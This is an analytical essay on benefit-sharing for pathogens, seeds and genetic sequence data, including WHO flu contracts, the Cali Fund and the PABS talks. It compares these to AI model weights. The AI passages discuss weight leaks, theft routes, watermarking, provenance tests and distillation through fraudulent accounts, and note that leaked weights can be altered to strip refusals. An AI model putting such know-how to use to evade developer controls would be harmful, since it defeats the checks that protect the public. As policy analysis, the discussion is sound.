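In *Access by Design, Benefits if Convenient*, Rourke (2019) argued that the two contracts are better at getting viruses to companies than at getting vaccines to countries. SMTA 1 gives WHO access to the viruses, and SMTA 2 gives companies access. Both provide this access before a pandemic begins, but the vaccine comes afterwards. The country that supplied the virus has no contract with the company that used it, so if a French company failed to deliver, only WHO could take it to arbitration, not Indonesia.

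Even if the company delivers, the doses go to WHO, which is supposed to distribute them according to risk and need. Indonesia might supply the crucial virus and get no more vaccine than any other country with the same risk and need. That is a sensible way to ration vaccine in a pandemic, but it differs from the exchange Indonesia wanted in 2006.

Rourke found what may be a worse problem in the signed contracts. Contracts commonly have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event beyond its control keeps it from meeting its obligations. According to the Geneva briefing's summary of her findings, many of the manufacturers' clauses are broad and confidential, and some define force majeure to include pandemic influenza. Under that definition, a company could cite the pandemic as its reason for not delivering pandemic vaccine.

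COVID-19 showed that an export ban could also keep a company from fulfilling its promise. The Serum Institute of India was supposed to be a main supplier to COVAX, the international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines. In 2021 India banned vaccine exports, and the company couldn't fill orders for months. The company's SMTA 2, signed in October 2013, doesn't bind the Indian government. The 14 vaccine makers are spread over eight countries, so one ban wouldn't stop all supply, but in a severe pandemic several governments might well ban exports at once.

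Governments also reserve vaccine supplies for themselves. In August 2023 Britain signed the UKHSA's *Agreement for the reservation of manufacturing capacity and production and supply* (2023) with Seqirus, which had promised WHO 12.5% of its pandemic vaccine six years earlier. Seqirus can keep both promises if production goes to plan. If production falls short, both customers will have prior claims, and Britain could pass laws restricting exports.

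Production delays would also hold up WHO's supply, because it has been promised a percentage of output rather than a fixed number of doses. A promise of ten per cent provides no vaccine until production begins, so if the first batches take six months, WHO waits six months. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* describes the result as a "virtual" stockpile. The 2011 Framework had also called for a physical stockpile of 150 million doses of H5N1 vaccine, two thirds of it for developing countries with little or no vaccine of their own.

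WHO doesn't seem to have answered Rourke directly, but it takes a more confident view. WHO's *Influenza* (2024) calls SMTA 2 a "legally binding advance supply contract" that will give countries without their own supply some vaccine at the same time as others. WHO has a good case on timing. In 2006 Indonesia was at the back of a two-year queue, while a company that honours its SMTA 2 would hand over part of each batch as it is produced. But the contract can also bind WHO to the exemptions. Until WHO publishes the force majeure terms, there is no good reason to treat the whole 11% as secured.

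### Writing a better contract

Adam Strobeyko, who wrote the Geneva briefing's section on contracts, wants negotiators to learn from this when they design the PABS system, the planned successor, which would cover a wider range of pathogens and have a set-aside of 20%. His main complaint is that the standard contracts are not very uniform. The 2011 template left liability, termination, force majeure and governing law "to be agreed by the parties". One Japanese company's contract provides for arbitration in Geneva under International Chamber of Commerce rules, while some others start with conciliation, which isn't binding.

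He would fix these legal terms in advance and make them the same for everyone, except that liability terms could perhaps vary by type of manufacturer. He would ban or strictly limit confidential terms. The main text would include the force majeure clause, and a pandemic emergency wouldn't count as force majeure. Companies could still choose from a menu of benefits, since a syringe maker and a vaccine maker have different things to offer. He thinks lawyers could work out the finer drafting after governments agree on the main principles.

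Strobeyko would start enforcement with mediation and keep arbitration for serious breaches, because WHO can't routinely fight large companies in court. WHO could also suspend a company's access or declare the company ineligible. Losing access would probably worry a flu vaccine maker more than a lawsuit, because vaccine makers regularly need new viruses.

Strict access rules can also slow research. A recipient may pass viruses on only to someone who has an SMTA with WHO, and this delayed urgent shipments. WHO and its partners therefore introduced a "shipment notice", which allows the virus to be shipped while the contract is being negotiated. A recipient that won't accept the obligations is supposed to cancel its request. This was a reasonable choice for public health, but it weakens WHO's bargaining position, because a company that already has the virus has less reason to sign quickly.

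Knowledge Ecology International (KEI) doubts that companies will promise much in return for access. They may find viruses and sequences elsewhere, so the more WHO asks for, the fewer will sign. KEI would prefer a levy, perhaps 2%, on pandemic products with global sales above $100 million. The money would go to people who had openly shared useful viruses, data or know-how. At 2%, the maker of a vaccine with $1 billion in sales would owe $20 million, wherever it got the virus. But governments would have to agree to impose the levy, and since it would pay out after the vaccine had been sold, it wouldn't get anyone a dose during the emergency.

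### The counterpart for AI models

For a frontier model, the closest equivalent to a vaccine set-aside would be computing capacity reserved so that hospitals or power companies in poorer countries could run the model in a crisis. The developer could also give them early use of a new model for defence, before attackers have anything comparable. Either way, the developer would have to commit before the crisis. Once a wave of cyberattacks has started, its paying customers will want the same capacity, and a hospital without a contract will struggle to get it, as Indonesia did with oseltamivir.

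The developer would at least be promising access to a model that already exists, which it could open within hours, while a vaccine maker has to produce the doses first. But the developer's government could still block access. The US directive of June 2026 made Anthropic switch off two models. A hospital in Kenya with a signed promise of capacity on either of them would have lost access along with everyone else.

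## What happens when the thing shared can be copied?

The contracts for seeds and flu viruses work, as far as they do, because somebody holds something the user needs. A breeder who wants an old wheat has to order it from a genebank, which can attach terms. Digital sequence information weakens that control, because a user can read the gene from a file and anyone can copy the file for almost nothing. In 2024 governments gave up on tracking who used which sequence and asked whole industries for money instead. By the end of 2025 their new fund had received $1,000. Model weights are also a file, so any scheme that hands them out will face the same problem.

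### From the sample to the file

A sequencing machine reads the chemical letters in a sample's DNA or RNA and writes them out as text. A flu virus's genome has about 13,500 letters, enough to fill roughly five printed pages. Sequencing a human genome, which has 3 billion letters, cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 by the early 2020s. A laboratory that has the text can search it for useful genes or order the DNA from a company that builds it from chemicals. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's sequence appearing online, without waiting for a sample.

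Suppose the botanist from the earlier example sequences her shrub and finds the genes behind the antibacterial compound. She deposits the sequences in a public database, as journals expect. A drug company downloads the file, puts the genes into yeast and brews the compound in a tank. Her contract obliges her to go back to Cameroon before she passes on any leaves, but the company never asks for leaves. It has signed nothing, and it may not know which country the shrub came from.

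In *When science meets sovereignty*, Strobeyko reads the Convention on Biological Diversity and the Nagoya Protocol as covering only physical samples, so neither treaty would help Cameroon here. Many governments have tried to fill the gap with their own laws. The figure of 39 countries includes laws that only probably apply to sequence data from pathogens, while an academic review that Strobeyko cites found 22 countries with a codified position. Some of these laws require the same consent and contract for sequence data as for a sample. They are hard to enforce abroad because officials have no way of knowing when someone in another country opens a file.

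### Open databases and GISAID

In 1996 leading genome scientists agreed, in the Bermuda Principles, to release new DNA sequences online within 24 hours. Funders and journals later made such sharing close to mandatory. The main database is now the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC), which links GenBank in the United States, the European Nucleotide Archive in Britain and the DNA Data Bank of Japan. Anyone can use it anonymously. INSDC also forbids licences or other restrictions on its records, so countries can't set conditions on the use of sequences stored there.

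According to Strobeyko, INSDC has tens of millions of users and exchanges data with about 3,000 other databases. One study he cites found that 705 of 743 pathogen sequence databases linked to INSDC or downloaded from it. Much of this traffic is automated, so by the time a country objects to a record, many other databases may already have it. Since 2023 INSDC has required depositors to say where and when they collected a sample. That helps a country recognise its own material, but it doesn't show who read the record or what they made from it.

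GISAID, which began in 2008 as a database for flu viruses, checks users before giving them access. Some scientists had held back data because they feared that a faster team elsewhere would publish from it first and give them no credit. GISAID therefore requires users to register with their names and institutions, which other users can see, and to accept an access agreement. They must credit the laboratory that supplied the data, collaborate with it, and not share the data outside GISAID. GISAID can suspend or close the accounts of users who break these terms.

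GISAID's model was popular with laboratories in poorer countries, and its biggest test was the COVID-19 pandemic. GISAID came to hold the largest collection of the virus's genomes, which scientists used to track new variants. Soumya Swaminathan, then WHO's chief scientist, called it a "game-changer". GISAID had tens of thousands of users, compared with INSDC's tens of millions, so its success came from persuading people to contribute.

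The rules that reassured contributors also drew complaints. Advocates of open science objected that the ban on copying data elsewhere made genomes harder to compare and slowed research. Strobeyko also cites reporting in the journal Science that the philanthropist who runs GISAID had used multiple personas and had treated researchers and their submissions arbitrarily. If a database can close accounts, someone has to decide which ones, and GISAID's users had little protection if that person decided badly. Applicants to Anthropic's verification programme, which the company can withdraw at its sole discretion, are in a similar position.

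GISAID has leverage over its users mostly because they need the data it will add later. A laboratory tracking a changing virus needs new sequences, so it can't risk losing its account. The drug company in the botanist's example needs only one download, so losing its account would hardly matter to it. This probably explains why registration suits disease surveillance better than it would suit plant genes.

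### The Cali Fund

*Access and benefit sharing biological materials for machines* (Lawson, Englezos and Rourke, 2025) reports that governments in the Convention on Biological Diversity conceded in 2022 that they could not realistically trace every genetic sequence from its source to its users. Two years later, at their conference in Cali, Colombia, they set up a fund that doesn't depend on tracing. Companies in sectors that benefit from sequence data, such as drugs, cosmetics, biotechnology, agribusiness and technology, should pay the fund a share of what they earn, regardless of which sequences they used.

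The rate is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue, and it applies to companies that exceed at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. A cosmetics company with sales of $200 million and a profit of $30 million would pay $300,000 on its profit or $200,000 on its revenue, however many sequences its chemists had used. Companies with profit margins above 10% pay less on the revenue basis. A company that makes a loss would owe nothing on the profit basis.

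The fund covers only publicly available sequences, and universities and public databases don't have to pay into it. At least half of the money is for needs that indigenous peoples and local communities identify themselves. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, it is not an aid fund, because it relies on companies rather than donor governments.

The weak point is the word "should". Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024) reported that corporate lobbyists wanted "may", and that delegates ignored them but did not go as far as using "must". Supporters hoped that countries would write the payments into national law. Without such laws, the fund relies on goodwill.

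The Cali Fund has received very little so far. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) records $1,000 in contributions, $7 in interest and a $10 fee, which left $997 at the end of the year. The $1,000 came from TierraViva AI, a British start-up whose head, Paul Oldham, had worked on the early research for the fund, according to Devex's *The problem with zombie funds*. In October 2026, Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) still described the fund as "nearly empty".

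The fund's possible income is much larger than the $1,000 it raised in its first year. Makowska Curran (2026) identified 21,690 eligible companies in 100 countries and estimated that they would pay $3.6 billion a year if all of them took part, or about $166,000 each on average. The estimate falls to $0.9 billion with realistic voluntary uptake. Even the lower estimate looks optimistic after that first year, although the fund only opened in February 2025 and some companies may be waiting for clearer rules.

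Companies have a reason to wait because, as Strobeyko writes, it remains unclear how to prevent double payments under the fund, national laws and the WHO system for pathogens. In a statement published by the German Environment Ministry, the fund's supporters say they want countries to align their national rules with it. But a company that doesn't pay keeps the same access to the databases, so even if the law were completely clear, many finance directors would ask what their company was getting for its money.

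### What the October 2026 conference did

Governments returned to the problem in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Carbon Brief reports that they approved all the major texts. The president's draft decision on the fund, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, keeps the two rates and their "indicative" status. It would create a working group to develop the system further and report to the next conference, in 2028.

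The draft's main inducement for companies is a certificate. Only companies that pay money would get one, and it would cover the year of the payment. The fund's steering committee would start issuing certificates on a trial basis. A certificate is valuable if it protects the holder from other claims, but the draft leaves existing national rules untouched. It includes a question for governments about what they would have to change in their own laws to give certificates legal effect. Until enough governments make those changes, a certificate does little more than show that the company paid.

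The draft also calls for a study of other ways to charge, including payments based on particular products and services. That would suit a large company that uses sequences in only a small part of its business, but it would bring back some of the tracing that the fund was supposed to avoid. Another paragraph invites views on the meaning of "direct and indirect use" of sequence data, which governments had made the basis for payment two years earlier.

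If the fund reached $150 million before the 2028 conference, the committee could begin paying out under a temporary formula. Half would go to developing countries and countries in economic transition, mostly according to an index of their biodiversity, and half to indigenous peoples and local communities. The fund would collect $150 million in two months on Makowska Curran's voluntary estimate. The Convention's closing press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists nearly $2 billion in new money for biodiversity and doesn't mention the Cali Fund.

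Some critics object to more than the empty account. *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), published on Forest & Finance's website by the CBD Alliance, a civil society network, warned that the system must not become another way to extract and sell genetic resources without consent. A charge on whole industries does give up consent. Cameroon might eventually receive a payment, but it would have no say over what the drug company did with the shrub's genes.

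### Charging for being in the business

The high seas have no provider country. The treaty on biodiversity in those waters, adopted in 2023 and in force since January 2026, explicitly covers sequence data from marine life. Lawson and colleagues mention that it includes a system of identifiers meant to link research results back to the original collection. The first payments don't depend on those identifiers. Each year, developed countries that have joined pay into a special fund half as much as they contribute to the treaty's budget. The parties can later decide on other methods, such as payments when a product reaches the market.

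Across these systems, payment has moved steadily away from the individual use.

| Scheme | What makes a payment due | Who pays | What a non-payer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed contract | Sales of a closed variety bred from genebank material | The seed company | Arbitration, if anyone finds out |
| WHO's flu contribution | Use of the laboratory network | Makers of flu products | Its relations with the network that supplies its viruses |
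| Cali Fund | Being a large company in a listed sector | The company, if it chooses to | Going without a certificate |
| High seas treaty | Being a developed country in the treaty | The government | A breach of the treaty |

Charging companies for operating in an industry avoids having to trace where each sequence came from or argue about which of 250 sequences mattered. But it also removes the link between what a company pays and what it receives. The flu contribution has raised hundreds of millions of dollars because vaccine makers depend on a network and would not want to damage their relationship with it. The Cali Fund uses the same kind of simple charge but has nothing to withhold from companies that don't pay. Governments would probably have to collect the charge as a tax to make it work for freely available data, and they have not agreed to do so.

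Strobeyko suggests a compromise for pathogens that would leave access to the sequences easy and attach enforceable duties to later events that are harder to hide, such as a publication, a patent or the sale of a product. Users would have to disclose the identifiers of the sequences they had relied on. This is sensible because a company that downloaded a file in secret would still have to sell its vaccine openly. But the scheme depends on the company knowing, and admitting, which sequences it used.

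### Genetic data inside an AI model

AI makes that admission much harder to check. Lawson and colleagues, legal scholars at Griffith University in Australia, distinguish a model's training data, its test data and the data that users enter into the finished model. A company might, for example, train a model on 10 million protein sequences from 100 countries and then use it to design an enzyme for washing powder.

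Each training sequence shifted the model's weights slightly, and the finished enzyme may resemble none of them. The test sequences also influenced the product, because they helped the company decide which version of the model to keep, but the enzyme may contain no trace of them. If the company used the model to improve a known enzyme, that one sequence is easy to identify. The other 10 million are hard to connect to the product, yet benefit sharing as governments conceived it requires someone to trace a product back to its source.

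Lawson and colleagues see some hope in explainable AI, methods for working out why a model gave a particular answer. If such a method could measure how much each input influenced the enzyme, providers of the more influential data could claim a larger share. But Lawson and colleagues accept that the most capable kinds of model generally can't give reasons a person would understand. Even with a perfect measurement, the payments might be small. If the company owed $1 million in royalties and divided it among 10 million sequences, the average sequence would earn ten cents.

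Without such a measurement, they expect every owner of input data to make broad claims on the results. Too many owners could then block one another and leave useful data unused, which economists call a tragedy of the anticommons. Much of the data also has no identifiable owner, because it has sat in public databases for years. These are good arguments for charging AI companies as a sector, as the Cali decision already proposes, but they don't make the companies pay.

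### Why nobody can recall a model

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. It would fit on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer it in a little over two hours. Every copy is as good as the original. Unlike seeds, which have to be regrown every so often to stay alive, a copy needs only a working disk.

A developer can't recall a copy of a model's weights because it has no connection to the copy. The holder can run the weights on computers that never contact the developer, and can alter them to remove any check or refusal the developer built in. A corrected version reaches only the people who choose to install it. When the US directive arrived in June 2026, Anthropic could switch off two models because customers were using them on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. If its 200 or so partners had held the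 weights, the company could only have asked them to delete their copies and hoped they did.

Secure handling helps before a leak, but the risk grows with the number of recipients. Suppose that each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a copy, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 20 recipients and about 87% with 200. The 1% is only an illustration, but a programme wide enough to satisfy people who want fair access would need extremely careful members.

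The early record of sharing model weights with selected users isn't encouraging. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Both leaks came from people who were allowed to have the weights, not from break-ins, and an access agreement would increase the number of people with that permission.

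Theft is a separate danger, even if the developer shares nothing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND Corporation, 2024) describes 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer to get its weights, from bribing staff to compromising suppliers. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Those were designs, not weights, but the case shows that an insider can take valuable files from a company with a large security budget.

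### Recognising a derived model

A developer may be able to recognise a copy of its model even if nobody can recall it. This also matters for benefit sharing, because a duty that extends to a model's descendants is of little use if nobody can tell which models are descendants. Developers have two broad ways of identifying copies and descendants.

A developer can make a leaked model easier to trace by putting a watermark in it before release. The developer might train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, or make tiny changes to the weights that differ for each recipient. Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, said that the company's leaked model carried a watermark. Even a perfect watermark only helps the developer identify who was responsible after the file is public.

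The other way is to compare two models afterwards. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately are unlikely to end up with closely matching weights, while a model adjusted for a new purpose usually keeps weights close to its parent's. The tester needs the suspected copy's weights to make this comparison. If the model is available only through a chat window, the tester has to rely on its answers.

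Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena tried the second kind of comparison in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). They gave the same prompts to a suspected parent model and its child and measured how often the two agreed on the next word. They then checked whether the child agreed with the suspected parent more often than with unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of those the test flagged were derived from the suspected parent, and the test found 80 to 90% of all the derived models.

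That is impressive for a test that doesn't use either model's internals. It is good enough to justify an investigation, but 5 to 10 wrong accusations in every 100 would be too many if payment or punishment followed automatically. The models were also small, with at most 4 billion weights, so the figures may not carry over to frontier models. People who want to hide a model's origin can keep changing the model until the resemblance fades, and they have more reason to try than the hobbyists whose models fill a public collection. A test also can't be run on a model its owner keeps private. Provenance tests could still be quite useful to an honest company that has lost track of its licences.

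### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can benefit from a model without having its weights. It can send the model many questions, save the answers and train its own model to give similar ones. This is called distillation. Companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but the big developers' terms of service forbid other companies from using it on theirs.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer might have as many, so a limit on each account would not have stopped them. The evidence is in the accusers'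 own logs, and both compete with the companies they accused.

Distillation is hard to prove from the finished product. The student has its own weights, so comparing them with the teacher's would reveal nothing. Its answers may resemble the teacher's, but so might those of a model trained on web pages where users had posted the teacher's answers. The botanist's drug company is in much the same position, because its yeast gives it the useful part of the shrub without any of the leaves.

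The complaint is somewhat ironic, since the developers who object to others learning from their outputs trained their own models on text whose authors had mostly not agreed to it. Anyone who sees the suppliers of training data as the true providers will have limited sympathy. Whoever is right, hosted access slows copying but does not prevent it. The developer keeps the model file and has records that can expose a large copying campaign, which is more than INSDC could offer Cameroon.

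Hosted access also gives the developer the kind of leverage that GISAID has. Models improve quickly, so customers who want later versions have a reason to keep to the current terms. Someone who has downloaded the weights already has a complete product and needs the developer only for a better one.

### What a charge on the AI business could reach

Because tracing is so unreliable, a benefit-sharing scheme for AI might do better to charge companies according to size, as the Cali Fund does. At 0.1% of revenue, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would owe $10 million a year, whichever models it had built on. The charge would have to be based on revenue because a developer that spends everything it earns on computing power has no profit to share. It would also avoid the fault in the seed contract's exemption for open varieties, since a company would pay the same whether or not it published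 its weights.

Governments would have difficulty deciding who is in the business. A company that trains frontier models clearly is, and so is a cloud company that rents them out. A bank that answers its customers with a chatbot is harder to classify, and the Cali Fund's unresolved debate over "indirect use" suggests that such cases could take years to settle. Governments would also need to make payment compulsory, or find something that developers want and can get only by paying.

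The charge could only deal with the money. Even if every large AI company paid its share, a hospital could still be attacked by someone running a leaked model on rented computers, who has no revenue to declare and has never agreed to any terms.

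## Should the resource be handed over or used where it is kept?

A holder who worries about copying can keep the file and let other people use it in place. AI companies already sell access to most frontier models this way. In July 2026, African governments proposed the same arrangement for the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, during talks on the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) system that the WHO Pandemic Agreement calls for. The European Union proposed instead to keep today's open databases running. The dispute resembles the one over model weights, except that here the poorer countries want to keep the sequences where they are and the richer ones want to download them.

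### What Article 12 promises

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the working rules for sharing pathogens to an annex. Article 12 sets the annex's aims. Countries are to share pathogens and their sequences quickly, and users are to share the benefits quickly and fairly, with the two "on an equal footing". Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a briefing for a German political foundation, adds that the system should make samples and sequences traceable while preserving open access to data and the speed researchers need. It is hard to meet all of these aims with one design.

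The most concrete benefit is that, in a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to set aside 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests for WHO as they make them. At least half of that would be free and the rest would be sold at affordable prices, according to the Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*. WHO would distribute the products based on risk and need. The 20% share is about twice what most flu vaccine makers have promised under their existing contracts.

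The African proposal would require companies to donate 10% of production and sell another 10% at cost, which is stricter than requiring an "affordable" price. If a company made 100 million doses for $4 each and normally sold them for $20, WHO would get 10 million free and pay $40 million for another 10 million. At an "affordable" $10 a dose, the second batch would cost $100 million.

The 20% share applies only to a pandemic emergency, the highest level of alarm. For a public health emergency of international concern, the level below, Article 12 requires only "options regarding access" in contracts with manufacturers, so they would not have to provide a fixed share of production during an Ebola outbreak confined to a few countries. Third World Network reported that the Africa Group, in which WHO's African members negotiate together, had wanted companies to donate at least 20% of production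 in these emergencies too, and at one point lowered its demand to 15%.

The word "participating" matters even more, because Article 12 sets out what manufacturers must do once they take part but doesn't require any to take part. The annex has to give them a reason, and the obvious one is access to the pathogens. If companies can get the pathogens without signing, the 20% could apply to very little production.

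### Where the talks stand

Countries can't sign the Pandemic Agreement until they have adopted the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, MyJoyOnline reports. On 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave negotiators another year. Buder notes that the new mandate expressly includes legally binding contracts with WHO, which leaves less room for voluntary promises. More than 80 developing countries had already proposed draft standard contracts in December 2025.

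At the September round, delegates partly agreed on what happens when a country finds a dangerous pathogen. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, lists four steps: the country assesses the risk, WHO is notified, authorised bodies make the samples and sequences available, and each sample and sequence carries a permanent identifier. Delegates had not agreed to make any of these steps a legal duty. Many governments, mostly of richer countries, want notification within 24 hours of identification. Others want to finish a risk assessment first, since a virus in a remote bat cave may not yet threaten anyone.

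One delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that his side could not accept a duty to share while rich countries refused contracts at the early stages. The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, makes the same argument from the treaty text. Its *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) holds that the annex can't oblige states to share pathogens while leaving users free to opt out of sharing benefits. On the other side, the EU negotiator Americo Zampetti warned that "ideological polarisation" over access could derail the whole agreement (Cullinan 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

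In November, after two weeks of talks in Geneva, Brazil's ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Governments recommitted to finishing in time for the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). They have already missed one deadline, and the two designs they took home in July differ on a basic point.

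### A query travels to Uganda

The Africa Group's design, *The Federated Model*, keeps sequence data on computers that the provider country chooses. The country can run its own node, share a regional one with its neighbours, or use a recognised international host. WHO runs a central catalogue that records which sequences exist and where they are stored, but never holds the sequences themselves.

Take a Danish company that wants to design a vaccine against a virus found in Uganda. It would go through roughly these steps:

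1. The company registers with the catalogue, accepts a data access agreement and receives one credential that works everywhere. As a manufacturer, it also signs a benefit-sharing contract with WHO, which contains the 20% set-aside.
2. It searches the catalogue, finds the virus and sends its analysis program to the Ugandan node. If Uganda has added terms of its own, the company accepts them with a click before it gets any results.
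3. The node runs the program on its own computers and logs the query against the sequence's identifier.
4. The results go back to Denmark. They can include family trees of related viruses, lists of mutations and the outputs of AI models. The raw sequence stays in Uganda.
5. If the company breaks the terms, the penalties start with a warning and rise to suspension of its credential, after which it can't query any node in the system.

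Physical samples have to travel because laboratories need to sequence them and test vaccines on them. A provider would send a sample only after the recipient accepted a standard material transfer agreement. A laboratory abroad that sequenced the sample would have to put the data into the provider's node and keep no copy.

The Conference of the Parties (all the countries in the agreement) would make the rules, and a certification board would approve hosts and could withdraw approval. Neither WHO nor the host would write the terms. *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Algeria, speaking for the African states, contrasted this with designs that leave open "parallel channels".

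Sources differ on how strict the rule on downloads is. The Africa Group's own document allows none, even in an emergency. But in *Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system*, written for Third World Network, Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2026) report that the hub would block downloads unless the provider country permitted them. If provider countries could permit downloads, the design would be much closer to the European one.

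### Five minutes or thirty

The European Union and others object that routing everything through one system could slow access to pathogen data. The Africa Group replies that federated queries return in about 5 to 30 minutes, depending on dataset size, and that the European Genomic Data Infrastructure already works this way across 22 countries.

The figure comes from the Africa Group itself and covers one query. Research usually takes many queries, each depending on the last. A hundred in a row would take between 8 and 50 hours, while a scientist with the file on her laptop might finish them in an afternoon. But virus genomes are tiny compared with human ones, so the computing should be light. A vaccine developer would worry more about waiting a week for a credential, or about a node losing power. African negotiators know that many countries lack the equipment. They want the deal to include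 money and technical support for laboratories, and regional nodes for states that can't yet host their own.

So the objection about speed looks manageable to me only if somebody pays for the nodes.

### What leaves with the results

The Africa Group claims that its design makes mass copying "structurally impossible rather than merely prohibited". This is too strong, because the results can contain what the rule is supposed to protect.

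A list of mutations records how a new virus's genome differs from a known one. If the known genome is public, anyone with the list can rebuild the new genome in seconds. An alignment, another permitted result, shows sequences side by side, letter by letter. The node could withhold these results, but then nobody could make a vaccine. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for part of the virus, so its maker needs the exact sequence of that part.

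Genetic data can also escape control through samples, because a laboratory that has the virus and a sequencing machine can read the genome. The Africa Group's rule that handling a sample gives no right to the data is a good contract term, but it can't physically prevent sequencing. An infected traveller can also carry the virus abroad without any paperwork.

The design would leave a record. Every company that queried a node would have identified itself and accepted terms, and the results would carry the identifier. A government trying to enforce a contract would be much better off with this record than with none. The Brussels Times' *Open access or open extraction* argues for registration on the ground that if a drug company downloads a sequence anonymously, no record exists to enforce anything against.

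### The European traffic lights

The EU's *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), which Spain presented, starts from the premise that the system won't be the only way to get pathogens. Countries could go on making their own deals under the Nagoya Protocol, or share with laboratories and databases that WHO doesn't recognise. Within the system, a provider country would choose one of three settings for its samples and sequences:

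- Green: the user accepts basic terms, such as safety rules for a sample, and has no duty to share benefits.
- Orange: the user also commits to signing a benefit-sharing contract later.
- Red: the user gets nothing until it has signed the contract.

Existing databases would stay, including those that allow downloads without registration. All users would have some binding duties at all times, but these would vary by type of user, with lighter duties for a university than for a vaccine maker. Participating manufacturers would have contractual duties in an international emergency and in a pandemic. The slides don't quantify any of these duties.

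The EU wants people to compare its model with "today's fragmented reality" rather than with an ideal system that companies might not join. This argument has some merit. Alexandra Finch, who works on pandemic treaties, pointed out that scientists used a range of platforms in recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks, from open databases to GISAID, which checks its users. She thinks a hybrid fits that practice best and might bring in more benefits, if it has enforceable duties and persistent identifiers (Cullinan 2026, *Pandemic Talks*). Buder reports that industrialised countries also worry that requiring full contracts from the earliest stage of research would burden small companies and drive users out of the system.

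Third World Network objects mainly to the green setting. Sangeeta Shashikant, who coordinates its work on intellectual property, argues that a route with no benefit-sharing conditions breaks Article 12's promise of equal footing. *Legal experts reject WHO-proposed pathogen sharing model* (Muhoozi, 2026) reports that a group of legal experts took the same view in October. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan also note that the orange setting has no deadline for signing and no penalty for a user that never signs.

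The green setting could also make the other two ineffective. If a new virus reaches five countries, and four choose red while one chooses green, a vaccine company can get what it needs from the green one, and the other four gain nothing from exercising their sovereign choice. The EU could fairly answer that this already happens today, and would also happen under the federated model if the fifth country stayed out of the agreement. But under the hybrid, the bypass would have WHO's approval.

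In *EU proposes burdensome “Blended model”*, an earlier article on a draft of the plan, Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2026) doubted that poor countries would have much choice. Many laboratories in these countries depend on foreign grants, and a funder could insist on green. The evidence is an unnamed delegate and several scientists who said they had experienced such pressure, so it is hard to know how common it is. They also warned of administrative chaos if a hundred countries each pick their own settings. That seems exaggerated, since one setting for samples and one for sequences per country makes 200 entries, which fit in a spreadsheet. A fairer question is who would be liable when a laboratory applied the wrong setting.

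The developing countries have the better argument on anonymous downloads. If downloads are anonymous, WHO would have to find thousands of unknown users and then persuade them to pay. Anonymity is also a strange choice for sequences of potential pandemic viruses when AI tools and commercial DNA synthesis make sequences easier to misuse. Requiring registration needn't end openness. According to Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, managers of Pathoplexus, a newer open database, reportedly told negotiators that registering users was not necessarily against its values.

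### Asking at the pharmacy door

Knowledge Ecology International (KEI) rejects the premise, shared by both models, that governments should use access to pathogens as leverage. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, its director James Love (2026) proposes that a manufacturer would have to show that it has a binding supply agreement with WHO before it could register or sell a pandemic product in a country. This requirement would apply whether or not the manufacturer had used a sample or sequence from the PABS system.

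His practical reason is that companies can often get a pathogen elsewhere. COVID-19 spread so widely that samples were easy to find, and many countries have already signed agreements to share pathogens outside the PABS system. He also thinks that restrictions would slow science, because researchers would need a chain of permissions to combine sequences with clinical records, protein structures, wastewater data and much else.

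Love's remaining reason is that, as Lawson and colleagues also argue, nobody can show which training sequence led to an AI-designed drug, except in rare cases where the model has memorised a sequence.

This hurts a system that charges for the use of particular sequences. It hurts the federated model less, because the set-aside there is "origin neutral", so a manufacturer that has signed owes its 20% no matter which country's data it used. The federated model is more vulnerable to Love's first point, because a company that finds the virus elsewhere never has to sign.

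Love concedes that manufacturers or countries could "in theory" ignore KEI's rule, and that governments put national security first in parts of the COVID-19 response. But he says this is true of any PABS system. The rule would have more force if enough countries enforced it and donors bought only from companies that complied, because a company can find another source for a virus but can't replace the German or Brazilian market.

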